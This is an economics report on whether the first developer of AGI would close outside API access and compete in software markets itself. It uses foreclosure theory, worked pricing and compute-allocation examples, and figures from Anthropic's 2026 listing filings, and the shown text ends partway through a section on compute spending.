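# Would the first company to build AGI stop selling access to it and take over software markets itself?

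## The question and how AI models are sold now

Some investors, journalists and writers on AI forums predict that the first company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would stop selling access to it. AGI means AI that can do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as skilled people. A single such system could keep a bakery's accounts, rewrite its ordering software and negotiate its lease by email. Those who make this prediction argue that the company would earn more by using the system than by renting it out, so it would end outside access, build the software that other firms now build, and take those firms' customers.

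Ending sales of access to AGI would reverse how the business works in late 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other developers train frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. They sell access to most of these models to anyone who pays, including competitors.

### How developers sell their models

AI developers sell much of the access to their models through an application programming interface, or API, a paid connection that lets another firm's software use the model. When a traveller asks a hotel-booking site's chat assistant about late check-in, for example, the site can send the question over an API to a developer's model and show the reply under its own name. The booking site is then an application company, a firm whose product runs on a model it pays another company to use.

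Developers charge for this use by the token, a small unit of text that is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, citing Anthropic's price list, gives the price of a model called Claude Fable 5.1 as $10 per million tokens the customer sends and $50 per million tokens the model writes. At those rates, summarizing a 10,000-token contract in 1,000 tokens costs 15 cents. Jobs with many steps cost far more, and an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* cites rising token use per task as one cause of Anthropic's growth. Prices also change quickly. Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by a fifth in September 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

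Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that large customers commit to spending millions of dollars a year in return for a discount. The piece draws on *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, an article in The Information, a subscription news site that covers the technology business. Anthropic ends the discount once a customer has used up what it bought, and OpenAI has been more flexible to win those customers over.

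Many buyers get Anthropic's Claude models through an account they already have with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and never deal with Anthropic directly. The cloud provider bills them, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026) takes the 48% figure from the filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing, in which the company calls the three cloud providers "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". These providers also rent Anthropic the chips on which Claude runs. To stop selling its best model, a developer in this position would have to withdraw it from platforms run by its own suppliers.

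AI companies also sell model access to rival developers. Meta trains frontier models and is one of Anthropic's largest customers, according to The Business Times' *Meta took aim at Anthropic*. People who know the companies told the reporters that Meta had used Claude to power and test Hatch, its unreleased personal assistant.

Besides selling access to their models, AI developers sell their own applications directly to end users. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Code. When a programmer asks it to fix a bug, it reads the project's files, edits them, runs the tests and returns the changes for review, according to the investor-research site Sacra. Cursor, a start-up, sells a competing coding tool and buys access to Claude models from Anthropic to run it. Most of the commercial worry comes from arrangements like this, in which a company's supplier also competes for its customers.

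Developers use their models internally, which brings in no payment. For example, engineers may have a model debug the program that will train its successor, whether or not the company also sells the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the listing documents to mean that Anthropic's business plan centres on AI that improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Customers, the company's own products and research all use the same compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that train and run models, so chips that are answering a booking site's questions cannot be used for training at the same time.

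Selling access also exposes a developer to copying. In distillation, a firm trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives the cheaper model much of the stronger one's ability. A retailer might send a hundred thousand customer complaints to an expensive model, save the replies, and train a small model to answer the same way.

An open-weight model needs no API, because its developer publishes the trained parameters (the numbers that make up the model) and anyone with the hardware can run it. *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026) reports that Meta released the open-weight model Muse Spark Open, which runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers, in October 2026, three days after it released Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. An accounting firm could run an open-weight model on its own computers without paying anyone per token. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* describes companies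 that already use both kinds, giving some of their tasks to cheap open-weight models from China.

### Four ways to treat the best model

A developer with a new best model has roughly four options, though real cases often fall between them. It can sell the model to everyone through its API, as developers usually did until 2026.

An AI company can sell a model late, in a weakened form, or only to buyers it chooses. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI had restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the Trump administration approved, an arrangement OpenAI described as temporary. That month Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5 with reduced performance for customers building their own AI software or hardware, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*. After complaints, Anthropic agreed to at least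 notify customers when they were getting a weaker model.

A developer can also keep the model to itself and sell only finished products and services that run on it. Anthropic came close to this in August 2026. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reports that it put its Mythos 5 model into a service that scans companies' code but still declined to release the model for general use. Customers of that service can have their code checked but cannot build a rival product on Mythos 5. However, the service was not the only way to use the model, because Anthropic had already given access to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

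A developer can also keep the model wholly internal. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, described something close to this in 2019, when the company had no revenue. When an interviewer asked how it would make money, he said OpenAI had made investors a "soft promise" that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask the system how to earn them a return. Brian Merchant recounts the exchange in a history of AI business models for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. Altman named no method, so the promise does not rule out selling access.

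In this report, withholding means anything short of open sale. Economists use a narrower term, foreclosure, for when a supplier refuses to sell an input, or makes it worse, in order to weaken buyers it competes with. The difference is the supplier's purpose, which outsiders can seldom see.

Whether a developer dominates software markets is a separate question from whether it stops selling access to its models. Anthropic kept selling models to Cursor while it built up Claude Code, which overtook both Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot in revenue, according to The Decoder. Anthropic passed its own customer without cutting off access, although coding tools are only one market and leading in revenue falls short of dominating it. In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, and the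 withdrawal did not win it any market. A company might also reserve a model for research because it wants the next model sooner, without competing with application companies.

Holding back a model is, on its own, weak evidence that a developer plans to take over software markets. Launching a competing product is also weak evidence that it will close its API.

### From forum argument to business news

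The argument was circulating on forums about AI risk by about 2025. In one version, once a model can set up and run a competitive business with little skill from its user, the developer can make more money by hiring some bright people to start those businesses in-house and keeping all the profit. Sceptics on the same forums answered that building models and using them are different skills, better left to different firms, and that technology executives would mismanage ventures in industries whose slowness they do not understand. Forum writers also suggested that a developer might withhold a model even without hoping to profit from using it, because the model could become so helpful to hackers that lawsuits and political pressure would make public access more trouble than it was worth.

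In 2026 people with money at stake took up the idea. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in April that it was only a matter of time before model makers alone had the most powerful models and everyone else got smaller, distilled versions. Casado sits on Cursor's board, so this would threaten his own investment. Two months later, some investors took the weakened Fable 5 as confirmation. Anthropic's launch of its design tool, Claude Design, added to the distrust. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had approached the design-software companies Figma and Canva as partners, but shortly before release expanded the tool's features until it competed with their products, and that Figma pulled out.

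By July the question was in headlines. Riehl (2026) raised it in *Does Anthropic want to eat your business?*, published by BetaKit, a Canadian site for start-up news. The news outlet Semafor extended the question beyond software. Developers send engineers to help customers install their models, and those engineers learn how banks, retailers and consulting firms operate. Semafor asked what would stop a developer with enough of that knowledge from opening a business that competes directly with law firms or design firms.

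The same month, Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* restated the prediction in business terms that no longer required AGI. It argues that the best strategy depends on a developer's lead, the time a rival needs to match its best model. It says a developer far ahead should sell access at a high markup, while one only slightly ahead may do better to keep its best model to itself and build products that competitors cannot match. The essay concedes that withholding the model would probably destroy API revenue, and it quotes Altman rejecting the idea that week: "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

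On 17 August 2026, The Information reported on whether Anthropic and OpenAI would keep selling their most advanced AI to businesses. 龙 summarised the report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*. According to the summary, conversations with researchers at frontier developers and with application companies had made it an open question in the industry whether current sales would last, and three pressures affected the answer.

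Safety was one reason to restrict the models customers could use. The Trump administration had pressed both companies to release some models in stages, with approval customer by customer. The companies might also weaken a public model at dangerous tasks, as Anthropic had done with Fable on cybersecurity. Neither has to weaken the model it uses in its own applications, so a restriction that a developer adopts purely for safety can still give its products an advantage over its customers' products.

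A former Anthropic researcher told The Information that preventing distillation completely was basically impossible, which gives a developer that fears copying another reason to sell less. Advocates of open-source software dispute that distillation is harmful, and argue that open models, including ones distilled from Anthropic's, help people defend against cyberattacks.

Some investors have warned application companies that Anthropic might reserve its most advanced technology for its own competing applications, which could earn more than the API. One counterargument is that Anthropic would give up billions of dollars in API sales and face a large antitrust investigation. Cursor and Harvey, which sells AI tools for legal work, have both begun training their own models to depend less on outside developers.

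Neither company had announced any such decision, and the investors and application companies who raised the alarm have an interest in keeping access open. The report is more useful for the motives it describes, since fear of misuse and fear of copying would both push a developer towards withholding access even if it had no plans to enter anyone else's market. By September customers had another reason to worry about supply. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reported unease among start-ups after both developers pledged to slow the pace of AI development.

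### What the full prediction needs

These versions differ a good deal in how much they claim. Casado's requires only that developers keep their best models to themselves. In the full prediction, the first developer of AGI both closes access and wins software markets in many sectors, and for that five conditions have to hold together:

1. Using the model pays more than selling it, even after the developer counts the API revenue it gives up.
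2. The developer has enough compute to serve the users it wins and to carry on its research.
3. Its lead lasts long enough for it to build products and move customers over before a rival sells, or publishes, a model as good.
4. It can enter many markets at once, including those where buyers want more than clever software.
5. Neither law nor politics stops it.

These five conditions are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities would give a misleading answer. A longer lead gives a developer more time to enter markets, but if Big Technology is right, it also raises the price the developer could charge for access, which strengthens the case for selling. Each market a developer takes gives regulators more reason to act. Part of the prediction could still come true if one condition fails. A developer short of compute might withhold its model and capture only a few lucrative markets,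 and a developer that courts forced to keep selling access might still outcompete its customers.

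## Whether exclusive use earns more than selling access

The first of the five conditions is that using the best model pays more than selling access to it.

### The case for keeping the model

An early argument for exclusive use, from the time of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, compares the price of the model's code with that of a programmer's. GPT-3.5's output cost $0.002 per thousand tokens, or $0.00002 for a line of code of about ten tokens. A fast programmer who types 400 working lines in an eight-hour day at $100 an hour costs $2 a line, or 100,000 times as much. GPT-3.5's code was less reliable than a professional's and hard to use in a large project. But once a model overcomes those problems, the argument goes, its owner would be foolish to keep selling code at that price. The owner could open a software house, where even a simple mobile app brings in $100,000 to $200,000, and then compete with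 the products of Adobe, Salesforce and SAP. Selling access would also invite copying, and the owner might be liable for what its customers did with the model.

The gap has narrowed since. At $50 per million output tokens, the price of Claude Fable 5.1, ten tokens cost $0.0005, about 1/4,000 of what the programmer costs. The actual difference is smaller, because a coding tool also uses tokens to read files, plan and retry. The gap is still big, but it doesn't prove that the developer is giving up profit by selling access. Tokens are cheap partly because several developers sell them, and a developer with no close rival could charge more.

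Bayesian Investor's *A Business Model for AI* (2025) describes a developer that becomes a start-up incubator. Ordinary incubators run short of talented founders, and a founder can usually run only one company at a time. If AIs do almost all the work, a start-up that needs more staff can run more copies of the model, and the main limit becomes compute or perhaps training data.

Abramovitch (2026), in *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, notes that the developers are losing money and thinks investors will fund roughly one more round of losses. He doubts that developers can cut research without falling behind, or charge much more while open competitors catch up within 6 to 12 months. That leaves using the models in-house, and his main example is trading, where he used to work.

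Suppose bitcoin costs 1% more on one exchange than on another, and $100 million a year can be traded on the difference. A firm that alone knows about the gap can earn $1 million a year. If a second firm finds out, competition between them might shrink the gap to 0.5%, so they would earn $500,000 together, or $250,000 each. Abramovitch's rule is that the total value of a trading advantage is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. Under that rule, ten firms would earn $100,000 a year together, and a developer that sold all ten the same trading model could hardly charge them more than that in total.

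Abramovitch puts the trading industry's net revenue at about $200 billion a year and thinks OpenAI or Anthropic could build an internal trading firm that makes $1 billion or more in under a year. He grants that models can't yet trade on their own, because better-informed traders would exploit their bad prices. A reader of *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $44 billion around that time, so $1 billion from trading would add only about 2%, which gives the company little reason to close the API. Abramovitch expects developers to keep their best models for a few very profitable industries rather than close the API, and perhaps to go on selling the second-best models or versions without the trading skills.

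Trading on company filings suits exclusive use unusually well. The advantage shrinks when other traders use the same model, a few tokens can lead to a very large profit, and a trading firm needs little besides good decisions, capital and staff, whom an AI developer can hire. Drug discovery suits it only partly. A single suggestion about a molecule could be worth millions, but someone still has to run laboratories and clinical trials. Bookkeeping for bakeries doesn't suit it at all, since a bakery loses nothing when one in another town uses the same model.

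Most business software is somewhere in between. A payroll program works just as well for employers after a competing program appears, but its seller can't charge as much. One of the essay's readers expected AI developers to take over software businesses first, because the developers' own executives already understand software and would struggle to run a pharmaceutical company.

### One monopoly profit

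The Chicago School answered this kind of argument long before AI. From the 1970s, this group of economists and lawyers made American antitrust policy more relaxed about companies that enter their customers' markets. Rey and Tirole (2006) explain the reasoning in *A Primer on Foreclosure*. When an input goes into one final product, there is only one monopoly profit to earn. The only supplier of the input can collect all of that profit through the input's price, so it gains nothing by also taking over its customers' business.

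A small example shows when this works. Suppose one company's AGI can translate phone calls automatically, no other company has a model that can, and running the translator costs nothing. Customers buy a quantity Q at a price P = 1 − Q, so at a price of 0.5 they buy 0.5 units.

If the developer keeps the model and sells the translator itself, it earns price times quantity, (1 − Q) × Q. It earns the most, 0.25, at Q = 0.5.

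If the developer instead sells access to many competing application companies and charges them 0.5 for each unit they sell, competition pushes their price down to their cost of 0.5. Customers again buy 0.5 units and the developer again earns 0.25, without having to build or market a translator.

The result changes if the developer charges a flat fee. Suppose ten companies pay a fixed sum for access and then compete as in the economist Augustin Cournot's model, each choosing how much to sell while taking the others' sales as given. An extra unit now costs them nothing. Each sells 1/11, the price falls to 1/11, and each earns 1/121 before the fee. The developer can collect at most 10/121, or about 0.083, because competition among the ten companies eliminates most of the profit it could otherwise collect.

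A single buyer causes a different problem. If the developer charges it 0.5 per unit, the buyer adds a markup and sells 0.25 units at 0.75. The developer earns 0.125 and the buyer earns 0.0625. Their total is less than the developer would have earned alone. Economists call this double marginalization. The two could avoid it by merging, or by replacing the per-unit charge with a flat fee of up to 0.25.

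Now suppose the outsiders' translators are better than the developer's, rather than equally good, perhaps because one company knows medical vocabulary and another knows how to sell to courts, and that demand rises to P = 1.2 − Q. The developer can then charge many competing companies 0.6 per unit and earn 0.36.

| How the developer uses the model | Price to customers | Developer earns |
|---|---|---|
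| Keeps it and sells the translator itself | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Sells access at 0.5 per unit to many competing companies | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Sells access at 0.5 per unit to ten Cournot competitors | 0.55 | 0.227 |
| Sells access for a flat fee to ten Cournot competitors | 0.09 | at most 0.083 |
| Sells access at 0.5 per unit to one company | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Sells access at 0.6 per unit to many competing companies with better translators | 0.60 | 0.36 |

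Whether selling access earns more than exclusive use therefore depends on how the developer charges and on what outsiders add. If the developer charges ten buyers a per-unit price, selling earns more once outsiders raise the most that anyone will pay from 1 to about 1.05. With one buyer, they would have to raise it to about 1.41. If instead the developer makes the better translator, exclusive use earns more, at 0.36 compared with 0.25 from selling.

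### Where per-token pricing falls

For some products, per-token pricing amounts to per-unit pricing. When a hotel-booking site's assistant answers another traveller, it uses more tokens, so the AI developer's income grows with the site's business.

Ordinary software is different, because a company pays for the tokens when it builds the program and can then copy the program for free. Suppose ten companies each spend $5,000 on tokens to build a payroll program. The AGI developer gets $50,000 whether a hundred employers subscribe or a million, and the ten companies then compete on price. This is much closer to the flat-fee row. Trading is similar, because reading an earnings report takes the same number of tokens whether the fund then trades $1,000 or $100 million. In the bitcoin example, a royalty of 0.9% on every trade would stop the funds from narrowing the gap much below 0.9%, and the developer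 would collect most of the original $1 million, which it couldn't do by charging for tokens.

The single-profit argument for expecting access to stay open works best for applications that call the model every time someone uses them. It is weaker against the full prediction, that AGI will take over software markets, because much of that software might need the model only while someone is writing or updating it.

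Another weakness of per-token pricing is that the price is the same however much the tokens are worth to the customer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this problem to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He said that tokens used to advise someone to restart a Mac might be worth a few cents, while tokens used to advise a drug company on which part of a molecule to move could be worth tens of millions of dollars.

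Adding a second market to the translator example shows how much the developer loses by charging everyone the same price. The second market has a quarter as many potential customers, but they will pay up to four times as much (P = 4 − 16Q). If the developer charges 0.5 in the first market and 2 in the second, it earns 0.25 from each, or 0.50 in total. With a single price, it earns at most about 0.37, by charging about 0.59. To earn the full 0.50, it has to stop customers in the second market from buying at the lower price. One way is to refuse them access and sell its own product there.

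Farrell and Weiser (2002), in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*, count this kind of price discrimination among the exceptions to the single-profit argument. In their example, a cable company that also sells internet connections may restrict video streaming, even though streaming makes the connections more valuable, because it would also make it harder to charge high markups for premium channels. An AI developer could similarly keep its API open to almost everyone and withhold the model only from drug companies or trading funds, which would fall far short of taking over software markets in general.

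A developer could also change how it charges. Amodei expected some form of "pay for results" to appear, along with charges that resemble an hourly wage. A fee that rises with a customer's sales would bring the developer back towards the second row of the table and weaken the case for keeping the model to itself. But a customer's results can be hard for the developer to measure. A hospital might agree to pay for each correctly coded bill, because both sides can count the bills, but a trading fund is unlikely to show its supplier which trades made money.

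### When a monopolist still gains by refusing

The developer in the table could promise to sell access at 0.5 and keep that promise. In 1990 Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole studied a supplier that makes private deals and that nobody can trust to limit its sales.

Suppose the developer offers two application companies enough access to sell 0.25 translators each, and charges each company 0.125. Together they would sell 0.5 translators at a price of 0.5, and the developer would collect the full 0.25. But once the second company has signed, the developer can gain by quietly selling more access to the first. The developer and the first company earn the most together if the first company sells 0.375 translators in total. The market price then falls to 0.375, and the two have 0.141 to share instead of 0.125. The second company would have paid 0.125 for access that brings in only 0.094. It expects this,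 so it refuses the original offer.

The developer sells each company enough access to make 1/3 of a unit and collects 2/9 in total, about 0.222. With ten companies it collects 0.083, the same as with flat fees. Rey and Tirole point out that the loss grows with the number of buyers and the similarity of their products. Patent holders have the same problem, since each licence they sell makes the earlier ones worth less. So do restaurant chains whose franchisees worry about another branch opening nearby.

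The company can solve the problem by keeping the model to itself and selling only the translator, but milder measures also work. A public price list helps because it lets each customer see what its competitors pay. Private discounts for large API customers weaken that assurance, most of all for customers that have committed their spending in advance. Unlike companies that pay as they go, these customers can't cut back when a competitor gets a better deal.

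The developer could also give one company the sole right to use the model in a market, for a flat fee of up to 0.25. In one version of the prediction on AI forums, large software companies such as Oracle pay developers to keep the best coding models from everyone else, because these companies have the most to lose if anyone can get good software written cheaply. Critics on the same forum replied that there were too many AI developers for such a deal to cover all of them. The deal would also leave the software market with the companies that have it now.

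A supplier may also refuse to sell to a customer that could later replace it. This is a separate exception to the single-profit argument because the supplier is protecting the market it already has. Farrell and Weiser list it as potential competition. Cursor is an example in AI. According to Abramovitch, it collects data on which code changes its users prefer and trains its own models on that data, so continued access to Claude may help Cursor become less dependent on it.

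The fear that a customer will launch a replacement can justify giving up money now. Suppose selling access earns 0.25 a year and exclusive use earns only 0.20, because outsiders make slightly better applications. Over two years, exclusive use earns 0.40. Selling earns 0.50 if no customer launches a replacement, but only 0.25 if one does so after the first year and takes all the business. On average, selling earns less than exclusive use if the chance of this is above 40%.

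Refusing to sell access protects the developer only if the customer can't learn the same things using another developer's model. Cursor already combines models from several developers. Losing access to one developer's models would make its product worse for a while, but Cursor would still learn from its users which code changes they like.

Rival suppliers also weaken the other reasons for refusal. Rey and Tirole find that a company which owns both the input and an application will often still supply its competitors if they could otherwise buy an inferior substitute. Suppose a competing translator company can switch to a rival developer's model, but has to spend an extra 0.3 per unit correcting that model's mistakes. If the first developer refuses access, its own translator earns 0.188. If it sells access at just under 0.3, the competitor sells almost the same amount as it would using the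 rival's model, so the developer's translator still earns about 0.188, and the developer earns another 0.04 from selling access.

This seems closest to the situation in late 2026, when several developers sell frontier models. The first AGI might have no substitute for a while, which would give its developer stronger reasons to refuse to sell access and more power to charge a high price for it.

### What outsiders add

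In the table, good outside applications raised the developer's earnings by 44%. Farrell and Weiser explain why even a monopolist should usually want them. In their example, a company has a monopoly on game consoles. If many studios compete to make games, the games are worth $100 to each console buyer. If one company controls all the games, they are worth only $70, because there are fewer of them and they cost more. A console maker that takes over the games market therefore has to cut its console price by $30 or lose sales. If it makes $20 per user on games, it ends up $10 per user worse off, and the takeover is profitable only if it makes more than $30 per user.

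Farrell and Weiser call the principle "internalizing complementary efficiencies", meaning that good applications increase the platform owner's own sales. They also list eight ways it can fail, one of which is a price cap. When regulators held down the price of local telephone service, AT&T had a reason to make its money on overpriced telephones instead. If a government capped the price of access to AGI, the developer would have the same reason to move into applications. Farrell and Weiser know of no comparable list of reasons why a monopolist would open its platform too much, so when the principle fails, the platform tends to end up too closed.

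A platform owner can lose outside applications even if it keeps its platform open, because other companies may not want to depend on a competitor. In 2002 Palm, which made early handheld computers, was splitting off its operating system partly to reassure other manufacturers that it wouldn't favour its own devices. AT&T had spun off its equipment business, Lucent, perhaps for a similar reason, since many of the telephone companies that bought its equipment were about to compete with AT&T. Figma's withdrawal from the launch of Claude Design suggests that AI developers face the same problem. Each product a developer launches may make some of its API customers look for another supplier.

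A reader of Abramovitch's essay asked why AI would be different from shopping centres and airports, whose owners rent space to outside shops and coffee chains. Abramovitch replied that a shopping centre's owner is good at building and owning property, that a good location lets it collect most of the profit as rent, and that selling coffee is a low-margin business that others do better. He thinks the comparison fails in industries with very high margins, where exclusive use of the best model is worth a lot.

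The comparison also depends on how landlords charge. They can raise the rent when a centre gets busier, and in many leases they take a share of a shop's sales, which is close to the per-unit row. A developer selling tokens gets no share of the sales when a customer uses them to write a program once and sells a million copies.

Whether a developer should run an application itself also depends on which models the application needs. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a merger between a developer and one application company. In the first period, the application company pays a fee for each use and works to adapt the model to its customers. In the second, another developer offers a comparable model at a low price. The merger removes the fee, so the application company puts more effort into adapting the model. But it also ties the application to its owner's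 model, even when the new one would take less effort to adapt.

The merger raises the partners' combined profit if the application company's experience with one particular model makes that model much cheaper to adapt the next time, but can lower it otherwise. In the paper's numerical example, with no such learning, the formulas give a combined profit of 31.25 for the merged company and 43.36 for the two separate ones. Experience has to cut the cost of adapting the same model again by about 44% for the merger to break even. The merger looks better in an extension where the merged company can also use the newcomer's model for some of its work.

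Their model has one application company and two roughly equal AI models, so it applies more to owning an application than to closing an API. The first AGI would have no equal to switch to, so losing the choice between models would matter little at the start and more as rivals caught up. AGI might also be good at adapting itself to new tasks. An application company's experience with one model would then be worth less, and the company could switch more easily.

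Amodei defends the API by arguing that outsiders find uses the developer wouldn't. He told Patel that while models improve quickly, new uses always appear that weren't possible three months earlier, and any finished product risks becoming irrelevant. Chatbots already have this problem, since a smarter model doesn't help the average user that much. The API lets people build directly on the newest model. He imagined a thousand people trying different ideas, of which a hundred become start-ups, ten become big successes, and two or three become the main way people use that generation of models.

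Taken literally, those numbers mean that an idea has about a 1 in 400 chance of becoming one of the main uses. A developer that closed its API and tried twenty ideas of its own would have about a 5% chance of finding one. If it kept the API open, it would be paid by all thousand, including those that fail, and could see from its billing records which customers were growing. That points towards selling access first and competing with the winners later, which doesn't require withholding access. Amodei said that Claude Code, by contrast, began as an internal tool that Anthropic's own programmers liked. He gave that as the reason Anthropic launched a coding product and not a pharmaceutical company, for which it lacked the resources.

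Amodei runs a company that sells access, so he has a reason to tell customers that access will last. His argument also gets weaker as models approach AGI, because an AGI could think up and test a thousand product ideas without outsiders. Patel made much the same point in the interview. If established banks and drug companies were slow to use a data centre full of AI geniuses, he said, "They'll start their own company." Amodei answered that clinical trials would speed up but still take time. That answer is good for drugs but weaker for software, where a developer can test an idea in an afternoon, although customers may still take months to switch.

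Amodei also described a more distant future in which AI models can build other AI models, anyone can build anything, and no business has lasting protection from competitors. In that world a developer would have trouble charging for access to its model, but competitors could copy its software just as easily as the model.

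## How scarce computing power is divided between customers, own products and research

The translator in the earlier examples cost nothing to run, but real models need chips, and developers in late 2026 can't get enough of them. A developer that wants to take over software markets needs compute for all its new users and has to take it from other uses.

To maximize profit, a developer compares what the last hour of chip time earns from the API, from its own products and from research. If the last hour earns $3 on the API and $5 on research, the developer should shift time from the API to research, and keep reallocating until the last hour earns the same in all three uses.

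### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 100 blocks of compute. It earns 10√x million dollars from x blocks in the API, 6√y million from y blocks in its own products and R√z million from z blocks in research, where R measures how valuable research is. The return on research is money the developer expects to make later from a better model. The square roots mean that each extra block earns less than the one before. One block in the API earns $10 million but four earn only $20 million, because the developer serves the highest-paying customers first.

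If R = 6 and the developer starts with an even split, one more block would earn about $0.87 million in the API but only $0.52 million in products or research, so the developer should move blocks to the API. It should stop at about 58 blocks for the API and 21 each for products and research, where one more block would earn about $0.66 million in any of them. With these formulas, the shares are always proportional to the squares of the three numbers. Here the squares are 100, 36 and 36.

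| Case | API | Own products | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 6 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| R = 16 | 26% | 9% | 65% |
| R = 30 | 10% | 3% | 87% |
| R = 6, but own products earn 30√y | 10% | 87% | 3% |

When R rises from 6 to 30, the API and the developer's own products each lose five-sixths of their compute. A developer that cuts outside sales to speed up its research therefore has less compute for winning software markets, though customers might mistake the cut for the start of a takeover. The developer moves compute into its own products only if those products become more profitable, as in the last row.

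When the API gets less compute, the developer can raise the price until demand fits the 10 blocks that are left, rather than refuse customers. In the example, each API block then earns about 2.5 times as much as before.

Closing the API completely reduces the developer's total return by 35% when R is 6, but by only 5% when R is 30, where a minor extra reason could be enough to close it. For example, closing the API might make research more valuable by making it harder for rivals to copy the model. An increase in R from 30 to 31.6 would make up for the loss, whereas from 6 it would have to nearly double, to about 11.7. Very valuable research therefore makes the API easier to give up, but the developer's own products still get only about 4 blocks after the closure.

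A shortage of compute is a weaker obstacle to taking over ordinary software than to taking over services that call the model all day. Four blocks won't run a chat assistant for every hotel in the world, but they might be plenty for writing payroll programs, which can then run without the model.

The developer can also get more chips. With ten times the compute and R at 30, the API gets about 97 blocks, up from 58, even though its share is much smaller.

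### Where Anthropic's compute goes

Anthropic's accounts show a similar pattern. They were published on 26 October 2026 in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in the first half of the year and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks down that spending, partly with its own estimates. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion (27%), free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, and training, research and internal use cost at least $5.93 billion (66%).

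A year earlier, paying customers took 44%. Their share then fell by more than a third, but the amount spent on serving them more than doubled because total spending grew so much. Research's 66% is close to the R = 16 row of the table. The match is loose, since the accounts combine API customers with users of Anthropic's own products, and the company doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

Anthropic also says in the filing that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had. It could have sold some of the compute it used for research, so it presumably expected that compute to be worth at least as much in research. Anthropic trains and serves Claude on the same four families of chips, according to the roadshow transcript that Willison (2026) published, so differences in hardware don't fully explain the choice. A company can't always interrupt a training run to meet a brief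 rise in demand, though, and it may keep prices below what customers would pay so that they don't leave.

Research can also make customers cheaper to serve, and sales raise the return on that research. Anthropic says a task costs about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, partly because of a lower price and partly because of better efficiency. A discovery that cut the compute needed to serve customers by a fifth would have saved Anthropic about $480 million in the first half of 2026. Closing the API would shrink such savings, because the company would have fewer customers to serve, and so lower the return on some research. The formulas above leave out this effect.

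### What Anthropic would lose by closing

Anthropic's S-1 filing says the company expects usage-based charges to remain "the substantial majority" of its revenue, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports. In 2025 it earned about $3.8 billion from usage and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), so usage brought in roughly 83% of the total. That share can include more than API sales, because businesses can also pay by use for Anthropic's own applications. A developer that closed its API but kept its products would therefore lose less than 83%.

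Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25% of its $33.24 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $8.3 billion, and none accounted for more than 10%. Many customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. A credible rumour that Anthropic planned to close its API could send a large customer to OpenAI or Google months before the closure, so even considering the plan is risky.

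Holding back only the newest model would also be expensive. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue, according to Yeni Şafak. If customers had no alternative, some would stay with an older model and the loss would be smaller than 80%, but they can switch while rivals keep releasing new models.

The S-1 figures suggest, as a rough estimate, that selling access reduces the computing power available for research now but pays for much more of it later. If Anthropic had served no paying customers in the first half of 2026, it would have freed $2.38 billion of compute, enough to increase research by about 40%. But by Tom's Hardware's estimate, the company kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue, or about $10.8 billion, after paying for serving, partner fees and marketing. At the prices Anthropic was already paying, that would buy 4.5 times as much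 compute as ending sales would have freed.

The delay is the weak point in this argument for selling. Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and extra chips at short notice are expensive. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, even though revenue rose from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion, according to the first amendment to its S-1, filed on 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). In the filing, Anthropic blamed mainly $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which costs "significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

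Suppose a developer's researchers think that six months of work with 40% more compute would get them to AGI before anyone else. Chips bought with customer revenue next year would arrive too late to help. The developer would then have a good reason to stop serving customers now and start again later, provided the customers come back.

### Bills that come due either way

Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on compute in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That share rose to nearly 60% in the third quarter, based on the $10 billion of compute spending that Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports.

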